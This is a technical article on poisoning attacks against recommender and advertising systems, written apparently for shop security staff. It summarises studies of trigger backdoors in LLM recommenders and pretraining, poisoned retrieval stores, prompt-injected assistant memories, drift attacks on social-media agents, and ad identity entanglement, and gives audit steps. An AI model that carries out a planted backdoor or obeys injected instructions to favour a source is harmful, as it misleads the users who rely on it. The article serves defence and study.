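Researchers tested a backdoor attack on LLaRA, a recommender that reads a user's history and picks one item from a list of candidates in the prompt. They used data from LastFM (music), MovieLens (films) and Steam (games), and poisoned 1% of the training examples. The triggers were a character code, the word "Ethereal" and a short sentence about dreams, each placed either at the end of an item's title or at a random point in it. Across all 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and position, the poisoned model picked the item with the trigger in 96% to 100% of tests, compared with at most 7% for a model trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary titles hardly changed. On LastFM, it was 47.5% without the attack and between 46.7% and 52.1% with it.

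These success rates are high, but the marked item was always already on the candidate list. A large shop usually first cuts its catalogue to a few dozen candidates with a system that needs less computing power, and the trigger can't help a press that isn't among them. The test sets also seem small, because the LastFM and MovieLens scores move in steps that would fit about 122 and 95 test cases. The LLaRA tests used a single poisoning rate, so they don't show how few fake users would be enough. If the running shop made one training example per customer, a 1% rate would mean about 2,020 fake accounts beside its 200,000 real ones. The attack on the second recommender, TALLRec, needed only one poisoned example, but TALLRec trained on just 16.

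The same paper proposes P-Scanner, a language model trained to detect whether a title contains inserted noise. A second language model writes practice triggers and learns to produce more of the ones P-Scanner misses. The two models take turns training. The practice titles came from Netflix, so P-Scanner had not trained on the datasets used in the test. A shop would run P-Scanner over its catalogue in advance and remove whatever it flags.

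| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | With P-Scanner | With every title reworded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character code | 96–100% | 0–0.1% | 2–10% |
| Single word | 98–100% | 15–52% | 43–86% |
| Sentence | 98–100% | 0–9% | 13–56% |

Rewording also damages unaltered titles. In the character-code test on LastFM, rewording cut accuracy from about 50% to 30%, while P-Scanner cut it to 41%. Instructing the recommender to watch for altered titles barely helped.

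P-Scanner assumes that a trigger makes a title read oddly, which explains why it does worst on single words. "Ethereal" is strange after the name of a war film, but "hearth-tested" on a kettle is ordinary sales language, and many product titles are strings of keywords that don't read smoothly even without a trigger. Ning and colleagues didn't test sales language or keyword titles, but the scanner would probably miss more triggers in a real catalogue than it did among films and games.

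### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

In an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and larger models got proportionally more text. The researchers tried to make the models write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from the start of a real document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random word fragments.

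The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed.

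The percentage of poisoned documents would matter if clean data counteracted them, as genuine ratings of the garlic press counteract fake ones. A product with 6,000 genuine ratings barely moves. But if nobody else uses the trigger, it resembles a product with no genuine ratings, because no clean document contradicts what the poisoned ones teach about it. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned text to learn the association, and that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. However, when they continued training a poisoned model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

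These results do not show that 250 fake purchases would backdoor the shop's recommender. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 word fragments, far more than a purchase record with a product title. The attack succeeded if the model produced any nonsense, whereas an attack on a recommender has to make it pick one particular product from a list. The models had also not gone through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

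*SilentCall* (2026) supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but its attack needed more than 250. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to make a hidden call to a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used in that first stage, then trained the models on clean data to type commands on a computer. The trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was instead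 a rare string of symbols in text the model read, the figure was 10.5%. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the often-cited 250, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

Two of their results are relevant to product text. First, an ordinary-looking trigger can work well, so scanners that look for unusual text may miss it. Second, documents that stated the rule in plain prose worked far better than imitation chats that demonstrated it (92.7% against 3.2% for the file-path trigger), so a filter that searches training text for fake conversations would miss the stronger attack.

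In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted brand preferences, which makes their study the closest to a seller's interests. They first estimated whether comments on other people's web pages could reach a model's training data. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. The estimate rests on simulated comments and one public set of filters.

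They then trained models on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroen over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the favoured brand won 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% without poison. After ordinary training as an assistant, the gap nearly closed, to 54.0% against 51.3%, and larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found larger models more vulnerable. One possible reason for the difference is that a general brand preference comes up in ordinary training, where other text can correct it, while a rule tied to a trigger mostly doesn't. Both studies tested models far smaller than today's leading ones, so a shop can't tell from them which trend applies to the model it buys.

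### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Changing the text that a finished model reads is easier than influencing its training. Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, attacked the retrieval store of a film recommender. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of adding stored passages to a model's prompt.) The system turned each film's text into a list of numbers, combined the films a user had watched into a profile, and retrieved the films closest to it. The attacker could change only the films' tags, and aimed to demote popular films and promote obscure ones. The attack gave each possible tag $t$ for a film $i$ a score:

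$$A'(t,i) = \log\!\left(\frac{P(t \mid \text{target})}{P(t \mid \text{original})}\right) \cdot s(t,i)$$

Here $P(t \mid \text{target})$ is the tag's share of all tags in the popularity group the film should come to resemble, $P(t \mid \text{original})$ is its share in the film's own group, and $s(t,i)$ measures how well the tag suits the film. The formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose "gift" makes up 4% of the tags on the shop's best-sellers and 1% of those on its obscure products, and its similarity to the garlic press is 0.5. The tag's score is log(4) × 0.5, or about 0.69.

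The results, from a MovieLens sample with 365 users and 3,079 films, suggest that the press's seller would gain little from this attack. Choosing one tag for each film lowered the hit rate for popular films from 32.3% to 30.2%, but it also lowered the rate for obscure films from 9.1% to 4.5%, when the attacker wanted it to rise. Drawing tags from one shared pool backfired, raising the rate for popular films to at least 40%. The test also let the attacker retag films throughout the catalogue. An outside seller at the shop can edit only their own listings, so they would need a catalogue supplier's access, or a feature that lets customers add tags, to demote a rival's best-seller this way.

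Nazary and colleagues suggest filling in missing tags and descriptions with generated text as a partial defence, but their figures make that doubtful for popular films. With the generated text added, altering one tag cut the hit rate from 37.5% to 19.8%, a much larger drop than without it. A follow-up, *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025), reports that careful changes to item text can alter recommendations and calls for checks on where such text comes from.

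In February 2026 Microsoft reported memory poisoning outside the laboratory, in a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its web page that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and a prompt injection, which is an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, the poisoned memory can influence its answers weeks later.

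Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups. Free software for making such buttons is available. The researchers counted attempts rather than successes, so their study is good evidence that companies will try the technique but provides little evidence of how often it works. The researchers say that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

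*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the underlying loop in two formulas:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

At the start of session $t$, the agent uses the request $x_t$ to look up relevant notes $c_t$ in its memory $M_{t-1}$. At the end, it updates the memory from $\tau_t$, the record of the session, which includes any text the agent read. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant about kettles on Monday, and one product description contains the line "safety-minded buyers always choose this brand". The assistant saves a note that the customer prefers the brand. When the customer asks for a toaster on Thursday, the assistant recommends the same brand, even if the seller deleted the line on Tuesday, because the note is still in memory.

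It is less certain how easily outsiders can do this. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker can reach the memory store directly or use the victim's login. One earlier attack did work through outside text, but it needed the agent to save the same message hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. But *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning, and that agents that save and recall more readily give attackers more opportunities.

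A feed can also go wrong when an AI agent does the browsing. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied agents that run a person's social media account and like posts on the person's behalf. The feed in their simulation gave each post the score

$$s(u,p) = \text{sim}(u,p)\,\Big(1 + \frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal L}\text{sim}(p,q)\Big)$$

where $\text{sim}(u,p)$ is the match between the user's profile and the post, and $\mathcal L$ is the set of posts the agent liked most recently (five in the main tests). The attacker writes a chain of posts. The earliest match the profile closely, and each later stage drifts further from it while staying close to the stage before. Suppose a post needs a match of 0.80 to enter the feed and a planted post has only 0.75. If the agent has just liked earlier posts in the chain that have a similarity of 0.95 to the planted post and 0.64 to the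 ordinary one, the planted post scores 0.75 × 1.95 = 1.46. The ordinary post scores 0.80 × 1.64 = 1.31 and drops below it. The drift has a limit. In the paper's theory, with a threshold of 0.80, no chain can carry a post whose match is below about 0.59.

Xing and colleagues tested 50 user profiles, with 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones for each user. Posts from the last stage filled half the feed after about 180 to 250 of the 400 rounds, depending on the language model behind the agent. Between 48 and 68 of the planted posts became candidates only because of earlier likes. A test with OpenClaw, a real agent program, showed a similar pattern. The attack plants text in the pool that the feed searches, and the account's like history, stored by the platform, then serves as a memory. The attack doesn't change any weights or require the agent to have its own memory.

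The simulation favoured the attacker, who knew the user's biography and had written one post in eleven. It ignored the age and popularity of posts. It also removed each post once the agent had liked it, which left fewer close matches over time and may have helped the later stages. The chain may matter less than the theory suggests, because 40 of the 50 users saw last-stage posts even when the attacker skipped the earlier stages. The experiment measured what the agent saw and liked, but didn't test whether the planted posts could make the agent do anything worse.

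### Finding the source of a suspicious recommendation

The clean-up depends on where the planted text ended up:

| Attack | What the attacker poisons | What removes the effect |
|---|---|---|
| BadRec | Training data | Retraining without the poisoned examples |
| Web comments (Graf and colleagues) | Training data of a bought model | Later training weakens it; otherwise a different model |
| Poison-RAG | Retrieval store | Restoring the old tags and rebuilding the search index |
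| AI Recommendation Poisoning | Assistant memory | Deleting the saved instruction |
| The Like Trap | The pool of posts, then the like history | Removing the posts and clearing the likes they attracted |

A shop that logs the right things can find out which case it faces. For each recommendation, the log should hold the model version, the candidates, the customer history that the model saw, the retrieved passages with their authors and edit dates, and any memories in the prompt. When staff find a strange recommendation, they can replay it on a copy of the system and take away one influence at a time:

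1. Replay the request unchanged about 20 times, because language models vary from run to run.
2. Replay it with the memory empty. If the odd product disappears, read the memories.
3. Put the memory back and swap each retrieved passage for an older version of the same text. If one swap changes the result, look up who made the edit. (Deleting the passage altogether would also remove true information, so a change would prove less.)
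4. Swap in the histories of 50 unrelated customers. A product that stays on top for all of them doesn't owe its place to anyone's tastes.
5. If the product survives all of this, suspect its title or the model itself, and test phrases.

Step 4 has some experimental support. Ning and colleagues tested a defence that alters the user's history and flags items whose rank doesn't change in response. It cut BadRec's success rate from nearly 100% to between 37% and 85%, so it still misses many attacks. Asking a language model whether a recommendation made sense left the success rate at about 98% or higher. Microsoft advises users to ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. The explanation may reveal a source, but it is more output from the same model, and the log is better evidence.

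Staff test a phrase by adding it to the title of a randomly chosen candidate and counting how often the model picks that product. Suppose there are 20 candidates, so the model picks a randomly chosen one about 5% of the time. Over 500 customers, adding "dishwasher safe" raises this to 7%, and adding "hearth-tested" raises it to 94%. A harmless phrase can have a large effect on some people, as "organic" might on customers who buy organic food, but a backdoor works on nearly everyone, including customers who have never bought kitchenware. The test should also cover descriptions and reviews, since either could contain a trigger.

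The hard part is choosing which phrases to test. Good candidates are words that are unusually common in the titles bought by accounts the shop has since closed as fake, or words that several unrelated sellers added in the same week. Clean results rule out only the phrases that staff tested, and only if they ran enough trials. Staff need about 210 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a trigger that works once in 70 attempts.

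Saved memories are easier to inspect, because they are usually short pieces of readable text. Microsoft suggests searching links to AI assistants for words such as "remember", "trusted source" and "in future conversations", and the same search works on memories. The shop could also look for identical sentences in many customers' memories, since customers rarely phrase a preference the same way. It should record whether each memory came from the customer's own message or from text that the assistant read, so that it can refuse to save brand preferences from product pages. The shop could also require customers to press send before the assistant acts on a prompt that arrived in a link, but this is only a partial protection, because a customer who wants the summary may press send without reading the whole prompt.

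## Auditing ad profiles and the links between customer identities

Like a shopping assistant's memory, the data that ad networks store can change what a customer sees without any change to a model, and ad networks have kept such data for much longer. They hold an interest profile for each browser and an identity graph that links one person's browsers and devices. They build both from reports they mostly can't check. A false entry in a profile wastes an advertiser's money. If the graph wrongly links two people, one may see the other's shopping.

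### What the network stores and what it can check

*Your Online Interests* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014) describes how DoubleClick, Google's ad exchange, built its profiles. The tag on a web page sent the exchange the page's address, keywords and description, along with the code in the visitor's cookie. The exchange used many such reports to file the browser under nested categories, such as films, then action films, then superhero films. For retargeting, the exchange kept a list of the cookies of browsers that had opened a certain page, such as a shop's kettle page, so a single visit was enough to put a browser on the list.

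Someone who shops on a laptop and a phone has two unrelated cookies. Google and Facebook can link them because people log in to their accounts on both devices. Criteo, a large retargeting company, has no accounts with shoppers, so it relies on merchants. When a customer signs in at a shop on a laptop, the shop's tag sends Criteo the customer's email address, usually as a hash (a fixed-length code computed from the address). If the same hash later arrives from a phone, Criteo links both devices to one person.

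The hash hides the address from a casual reader, but it can't be used to verify who supplied the address. Matching works only because the same address always gives the same hash, no matter who enters it.

| Signal | What the network does with it | What the signal alone can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| A page visit, reported by a tag | Adds interest categories and fills retargeting lists | That the person chose to open the page |
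| The advertiser's ID inside the tag | Decides whose retargeting list the browser joins | That the tag is running on the advertiser's own site |
| An email address or phone number | Links devices to one person | That the person using the browser owns it |
| An event from a merchant's server, sent with a secret key | Records purchases and matches them to people | That the merchant has confirmed the customer's address |

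### Profile pollution in 2013 and 2014

Profile pollution uses a hostile web page to put false activity into a real person's history. It works because sites treat any request from the victim's browser as the victim's own choice. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues tested the technique on three services in 2013.

| Service | What the researchers tried to promote | Result |
|---|---|---|
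| YouTube, new accounts | Videos from 100 popular channels | Promoted videos from every channel |
| YouTube, 22 volunteers | Videos from one modest channel | 14 volunteers saw one beside all three videos they watched |
| Google, recent searches | 846 sites already on the first page | 371 (44%) moved up |
| Google, long-term history | 4,959 sites already on the first page | 851 (17%) moved up and stayed there for 20 unrelated searches |
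| Amazon | 3,200 best-sellers | About 78% appeared among the recommendations |

The attack on recent searches wore off after ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first. The long-term attack was harder to carry out but lasted longer, with 72 of 100 promoted sites still ranking higher after 60 more searches. Its 17% success rate is generous, because the researchers tried up to 25 sets of search terms for each site and counted a success if any set worked. On Amazon, the success rate fell to 5% for gift cards, and less popular products were harder to promote.

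A site can block these attacks by accepting only requests that carry a token it issued itself. But Xing and colleagues point out that the site then can't learn from what people do elsewhere on the web. That may explain why services with so much to gain from personalisation had not blocked them.

Meng and colleagues showed how a publisher, a website that sells ad space, could make money by polluting its visitors' ad profiles. The publisher secretly loads the pages of advertisers who pay well, so that the ad exchange classifies its visitors as likely customers and sends them more expensive ads.

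To test this without deceiving anyone, the researchers collected a week of browsing from 619 people, which included 224,855 page visits. Automated browsers replayed the visits with and without pollution and recorded the DoubleClick ads they received. On a test page with two ad slots, polluting with a single advertiser's page raised the retargeted share of ads from about 2% to an average of 56%. The widely quoted 74% is the highest result for one advertiser. With five advertisers, the average reached 88%.

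Interest-based ads were harder to influence because one hidden visit is combined with everything else in a profile. The largest effect was a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of shopping ads. The share of health ads rose from 23% to 31%.

The researchers then estimated the effect on revenue at 19 real websites. Interest-based pollution raised it by 2.3% on average, retargeting pollution by 29.6%, and the two together by 33.9%. These estimates are based on Google's published index of ad prices by category, not on payments to the sites. The combined method roughly doubled estimated revenue at three sites but barely changed it at three others, one of which seemed to accept mainly car ads.

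The publisher and the exchange, which keeps a share of each sale, both profit from this fraud at advertisers' expense. If the running shop spends $2,000 a month on retargeting, and 30% of its ads go to people whom a recipe site has secretly put on the kettle list, the shop wastes $600 a month. Visitors get ads that don't match their interests. The publisher receives a larger payment but learns nothing about what its visitors do elsewhere, so no personal data leaks.

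At the time, DoubleClick didn't check which site its retargeting tag was running on. Meng and colleagues proposed tying each tag to the advertiser's own domain. They also advised sites to refuse to load inside other sites' pages, since on average only 4.6% of popular sites did so. Finally, they suggested that advertisers retarget only people who had put something in a basket and left. An advertiser can do this by itself, though it shrinks the audience.

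### Cart-ology: how a false link exposed browsing

An ad chosen for one person reveals something about that person to anyone else who sees it. Castelluccia, Kaafar and Tran measured this effect in *Betrayed by Your Ads!* (2012). They built Google interest profiles from the browsing of 40 volunteers, then tried to reconstruct the profiles from the resulting ads. About 79% of the categories they inferred were correct, and they recovered up to 58% of the categories in the real profiles. The sample profile in their paper includes job listings, dating, baby names and adoption. The attacker had to be able to watch the victim's connection, as an employer might, and could read the ads because Google sent them unencrypted at the time.

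Oh, Kanich and colleagues (2022), in *Cart-ology*, showed that an attacker could receive a person's ads from anywhere, knowing only the person's email address. They call the flaw identity entanglement. It rests on these assumptions:

- The victim has an account under that address with at least one merchant that works with the ad network, allows cookies and doesn't block ads.
- The network joins devices by email address and has no accounts with shoppers.
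- At least one merchant passes addresses to the network without confirming who owns them, or passes them in a form that the visitor's browser can alter. The victim need never have visited this merchant.
- The attacker has no access to the victim's devices, accounts or connection, and doesn't know what the victim has been looking at.

When a customer signs in at one merchant, the ad network links the customer's browser to their email address. Later, another merchant's site reports the same address from the attacker's browser. The network can't distinguish a customer's new phone from a stranger's computer, so it adds the attacker's browser to the customer's devices. From then on, that browser receives ads for things the customer has viewed.

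Either of two weaknesses was enough to let the false address in. Many merchants accepted any address a visitor gave them. The report also travelled through the visitor's own browser, and the researchers found nothing that would have let the network detect a change to it.

The researchers used only invented customers. In the main experiment, an automated browser with a false link to an invented customer collected ads for three days, as did four comparison browsers with no such link. To separate the customer's ads from everyone else's, Oh and colleagues gave each merchant and product the score

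$$\frac{\max(A-B,\;0)}{M}$$

where $A$ is the number of times its ads appeared in the linked browser, $B$ is the number in the comparison browsers, and $M$ is the largest count for any merchant or product in the linked browser. For example, if a kettle appears 40 times in the linked browser and twice in the others, and no product appears more often, it scores 38/40, or 0.95. A toaster that appears 25 times in one and 20 in the other scores 0.125, because most of those ads went to everyone.

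The merchant that the invented customer had visited had 95% more ads than any other merchant. Among that merchant's products, the one the customer had put in the basket had 64% more ads than any other. The effect of the link appeared after about 15 hours. Soon afterwards, a very similar product briefly scored higher than the right one, so an attacker who looked too early would have identified only the kind of product correctly.

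Ads from a hotel-booking site and an apartment-listing site revealed the most. They showed pictures of the properties the customer had viewed, and clicking an ad led to a page with the customer's search details, such as the number of guests and rooms. Anyone who received those ads could learn where the customer was planning to stay or hoping to live. The affected merchants also included Macy's, Zappos and Groupon.

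The link also worked in the other direction. When the researchers added an item to a shopping basket in the linked browser, ads for it began to appear in the customer's browser. An attacker could use this to embarrass or blackmail someone, for instance by filling a shared family computer with ads for pregnancy tests.

Most of the tests involved Criteo, but in one the researchers sent the false address only to Yahoo's analytics service and blocked all traffic to Criteo. The customer's merchant still had 35% more ads than the next most advertised merchant. False identity data can therefore spread from one advertising company to others, and removing a link at the first company may not remove it everywhere.

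Oh and colleagues tested how common the merchants' weakness was at the 334 sites they found among the 10,000 most popular that used Criteo's retargeting. They opened an account at each with an email address that didn't exist, and at 279 of them (84%) they could log in without confirming the address. This rate covers only large sites that used Criteo in about 2022. The researchers didn't run the full attack through all 279, so the number that would have passed on a false link is unknown.

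The study proves that the leak was possible but gives no success rate across many victims. Its invented customer, with one product in the basket, was also an easy case, because several products would split the merchant's ad budget and make each one stand out less. In some experiments, the researchers recovered only part of what the customer had done. Following thousands of people would take a separate browser profile for each, and might set off the network's fraud detection or use up the ad budgets that made the leak visible. However, a former partner or a stalker would be targeting only one person, whose address they already know.

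Entanglement is closer to reading a database than to membership inference in what it exposes, because the ad comes from a stored record of what the customer viewed and shows the product itself. The attacker sees only the part of the record that merchants pay to advertise, and never the customer's password, payment details or full order history.

### Criteo's response and the proposed fixes

Criteo acknowledged the attack, but months later the researchers knew of no change it had made in response. They blamed commercial incentives, because a network that checks links more strictly will match fewer devices and sell less precise ads. Their proposals address one of the two weaknesses more fully than the other.

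| Proposed fix | Stops altered reports | Stops unconfirmed addresses | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The merchant signs each report cryptographically | Yes | Only if the merchant checks ownership | The network needs keys for every merchant |
| The merchant's server sends the address directly to the network | Yes | Only if the merchant checks ownership | Customers can no longer see or block the transfer in their browser |
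| The network confirms ownership by emailing the customer | Yes | Yes | An extra step for customers, and less control for merchants |
| Customers use a different address at each merchant | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Customers must keep track of many addresses |

Signing is the easiest of the strong measures to adopt, and Oh and colleagues saw no technical barrier to it. A signature shows that an address was not altered in transit, but the address may still be wrong if nobody has confirmed it. A single careless or dishonest merchant in the network can therefore introduce a false link, which is why the researchers consider unconfirmed addresses the harder problem.

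### Is a false link data poisoning?

Entanglement corrupts a stored link that the network looks up when it chooses an ad. Unlike data poisoning, it doesn't require changing training data or retraining a model, and deleting the link should end the leak without retraining either.

The broader label is defensible because, as in poisoning, the attacker writes false data through an ordinary input and changes what the system does for someone else. The distinction is also less clear if the network trains models on its graph. Some methods use machine learning to guess from internet addresses and browsing which devices belong together. If a network trained such a model on links based on email addresses, each false link would become a false training example. Thousands of these might affect the model, though a single one would hardly matter.

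"Identity graph corruption" is the more useful name when choosing defences. A filter that searches training data for fake profiles would probably miss the link, because the attacker's browser looks like a customer's new phone. Differential privacy in the ad-ranking model wouldn't help either, because the leaked product comes from the stored record. Profile pollution belongs in the same category as entanglement because it first corrupts a retargeting list or an interest profile. It becomes data poisoning only if a model later trains on the polluted histories.

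### What changed between 2022 and 2026

When *Cart-ology* came out, Firefox and Safari already blocked third-party cookies, which let an ad network recognise a browser across sites, and Google planned to block them in Chrome too. But Google abandoned that plan in April 2025 and later announced the end of Privacy Sandbox, its project for targeting ads without following individuals, according to The Star's *Google could have made the Internet respect your privacy* (2025). Google's *Aktuelle Pläne für Privacy Sandbox-Technologien* gives low adoption as the reason for retiring Topics, Protected Audience and most of the project's other parts. In October 2026, Chrome users still had to find the setting to block these cookies themselves, according to InternetUA's *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати сторонні cookie* (2026).

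Matching by email address has become more important to the networks. Criteo's *Pass hashed emails through Cross-Device Event*, a help page that was online in August 2026, recommends it for reaching people on Safari and Firefox and following a shopper from phone to desktop. The page covers hashing formats and privacy notices but has no instruction for merchants to confirm that a visitor owns the address. Criteo's *SHA256 and MD5 (Preferred)* describes a move to a newer hashing method, which changes the format of the hash but doesn't verify that the right person supplied the address.

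Criteo also accepts phone numbers. Its *Pass phone numbers with OneTag* recommends them because people tend to keep one number for years while using several email addresses. This weakens the advice to use a different email address at each shop, since a customer who gives every shop the same mobile number is still easy to link across shops.

Server-side tracking, in which a merchant's server reports events directly to the network, has also become more common. It fixes one of the two weaknesses for the events it carries. For example, advertisers send purchase events to OpenAI from their own servers with a secret key, and OpenAI can match the events using customer identifiers. The key shows which merchant sent an event, but not whose email address is in it. Tealium's *Criteo Connector Setup Guide* notes that an email address may be enough for Criteo to use an event with no cookie-linked ID,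 which makes it even more important that the address is correct.

Browsers are still part of the process. Microsoft lets advertisers report events from a server but offers a small browser tag to connect its user IDs with theirs. Meta's *Server Event Parameters* explains that if a browser and a server report the same action within five minutes, Meta favours the browser's version. A shop that adds server-side tracking but leaves its old tags running therefore has both routes open.

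As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a fix for entanglement or a repeat of the experiment. Criteo may have added checks without announcing them. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* offers $175 to $4,500 for reports of security flaws through a private programme, so outsiders could easily have missed a repair. It is sensible for a shop to assume that the flaw may still exist until its network explains in writing how it now confirms a new device.

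In 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Criteo €40 million. Criteo had argued that people were unlikely to be identified from its browsing histories, IDs and hashed addresses, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) reports that the regulator was unconvinced. *Cart-ology* gives a practical reason to doubt Criteo's argument, because its attacker starts with the victim's email address and never has to decode a hash. CNIL's *Personalised advertising* adds that when people withdrew consent or asked for deletion, Criteo stopped showing them personalised ads but kept their identifier and browsing events. If a company handles requests this way, a false link between identities could remain after the customer asks for deletion.

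### What to check

Confirming email addresses stops attackers from introducing a false link through the running shop. They can still introduce one through any other merchant in the network, so to protect its own customers, the shop also has to limit what it shares with the network and what its ads show. An audit should cover both, and the shop can do most of it without the network's help.

Which identifiers does the network accept unverified?

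1. List every form where a visitor can type an email address or phone number, including guest checkout, newsletters and competitions. For each one, record whether a tag or server passes the entry to an ad network, and whether that happens before or after the customer confirms it.
2. Enter a test address that the shop owns and has never confirmed, and look in the shop's own tag and server logs to see whether it went out. The right result is that nothing leaves until confirmation. If 120,000 of the shop's 200,000 customers have confirmed their addresses, this rule costs it cross-device matching for the other 80,000 until they do the same.
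3. Ask the network whether it can detect a report that someone altered in the browser, and whether it rejects tags that run outside the shop's own domain. If the shop has moved to server-side reporting, check that the old browser tags no longer send identifiers.

How does anyone confirm a new device link?

4. Check that confirmation applies to the right browser. If a stranger signs up with a customer's address and the customer innocently clicks the link in the email, only the customer's browser should count as confirmed. A one-time code that the visitor must type into the original browser avoids the confusion, provided the customer doesn't pass it on.
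5. Ask the network what it requires before it adds a device to an existing person. One report from one merchant is weak evidence. Better answers include a waiting period, or a second confirmed sign-in at a different merchant, before the new device receives ads based on older browsing.
6. Ask whether a customer can see and remove linked devices, and whether removal also reaches the companies that received the link. Request a written answer on what the network deletes and what it merely stops using.

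What does an ad reveal to whoever sees it?

7. Look at the shop's retargeted ads as a stranger would. An ad for the shop in general reveals very little, an ad for kitchenware reveals somewhat more, and an ad with a picture of a particular pregnancy test may reveal a pregnancy. The shop should leave health goods out of retargeting altogether, and stop its tags from reporting visits to those pages, since the network can't leak what it never received.
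8. Click on the ads from a browser with no history. The page that opens should show the product and nothing about the person, with no saved search, basket, delivery town or first name.
9. Record complaints such as "I keep seeing ads for things I never looked at" or "my partner saw what I bought". Most will come from shared computers or ordinary matching errors, and those expose people as well. Several complaints about one customer's ads are a reason to ask the network for the list of linked devices and the date and source of each link.

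## Testing whether fake customers can reveal a real customer's history

A recommender can expose purchases without any false link between customers, because each purchase slightly changes what the system shows to other people. Someone who watches those changes may be able to work out what a particular customer bought, and fake accounts can make the changes easier to interpret.

### Watching the related-items lists

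The simplest version of the attack needs no fake accounts. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack that relied on information any visitor could see, mostly lists of related items. The attacker starts with some purchases they know the customer has made, perhaps from the customer's public reviews, and checks the related-items lists for those products every day. When the customer buys something new, the system counts it as slightly more similar to everything else the customer owns. If one product rises in many of those lists at once, the likely cause is that someone who owns all of those products has bought it.

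In essence, the attacker gives each candidate product $t$ the score

$$\text{score}(t)=\frac{|\{a\in A:\ \Delta(t,a)>0\}|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the set of known purchases whose figures the site has updated, and $\Delta(t,a)$ is the change in the link between $t$ and the known purchase $a$. If the score passes a threshold, the attacker concludes that the customer bought $t$. A higher threshold gives fewer conclusions, but more of them are right.

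Suppose a customer of the example shop has reviewed a fish kettle, a tortilla press and a left-handed peeler. One night, nicotine patches appear in the related-items lists of all three. Few people own all three products, so the customer probably bought the patches. If the customer had reviewed only best-sellers, hundreds of other people could have caused the same change.

| System | What the attacker knew about each person | Result |
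|---|---|---|
| Hunch (a quiz-based recommendation site), 5 volunteers | 15 answers | A third of the secret answers, with no errors |
| LibraryThing (books), 3 users | 200 books | 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
| Last.fm (music), 9 users | The 500 most-played tracks | For one user, 557 correct at 21% accuracy, or 7 correct at 70% |
| Amazon, 539 active reviewers | About 120 reviewed items | 787 inferences with at least five supporting items; accuracy unknown |
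| Simulated recommender using Netflix ratings, about 1,570 users | At least 100 films | 4.5% of one month's transactions, at 90% accuracy |

Hunch gave the attacker the most help, because it published the exact statistical link between every pair of answers and the volunteers answered all their questions together on request. On Amazon, the researchers couldn't see anyone's purchases, so they could confirm an inference only if the customer later reviewed the item. In one of the three such cases they describe, an old R&B album appeared or rose in the lists for three albums the customer had reviewed, while its sales rank improved from below 70,000th to above 15,000th. The customer reviewed it within two months.

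The Netflix simulation is the best guide to scale. The 4.5% is about 68 correct inferences in a month, across 1,570 people the attacker already knew a lot about. That is a low rate for mass surveillance, but even one correct inference may harm the person it is about.

The attacker also did more than guess from users' tastes. In a test with eight simulated Hunch users, watching how the published figures changed identified 74% of the secret answers, while a statistical prediction from the same figures identified 34%. Calandrino and colleagues had the most success with obscure items and smaller sites, where one person's activity makes a visible difference.

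### Copying a customer's history

The same paper describes an active variant, which the researchers didn't test. It applies to recommenders that look up each customer's $k$ nearest neighbours. The attacker creates $k$ fake accounts and gives each one the target's known purchases. Each fake account should then have the other $k-1$ fakes and the target as its neighbours. The fakes' histories contain only the copied purchases, so anything new the system recommends to them must come from the target's history.

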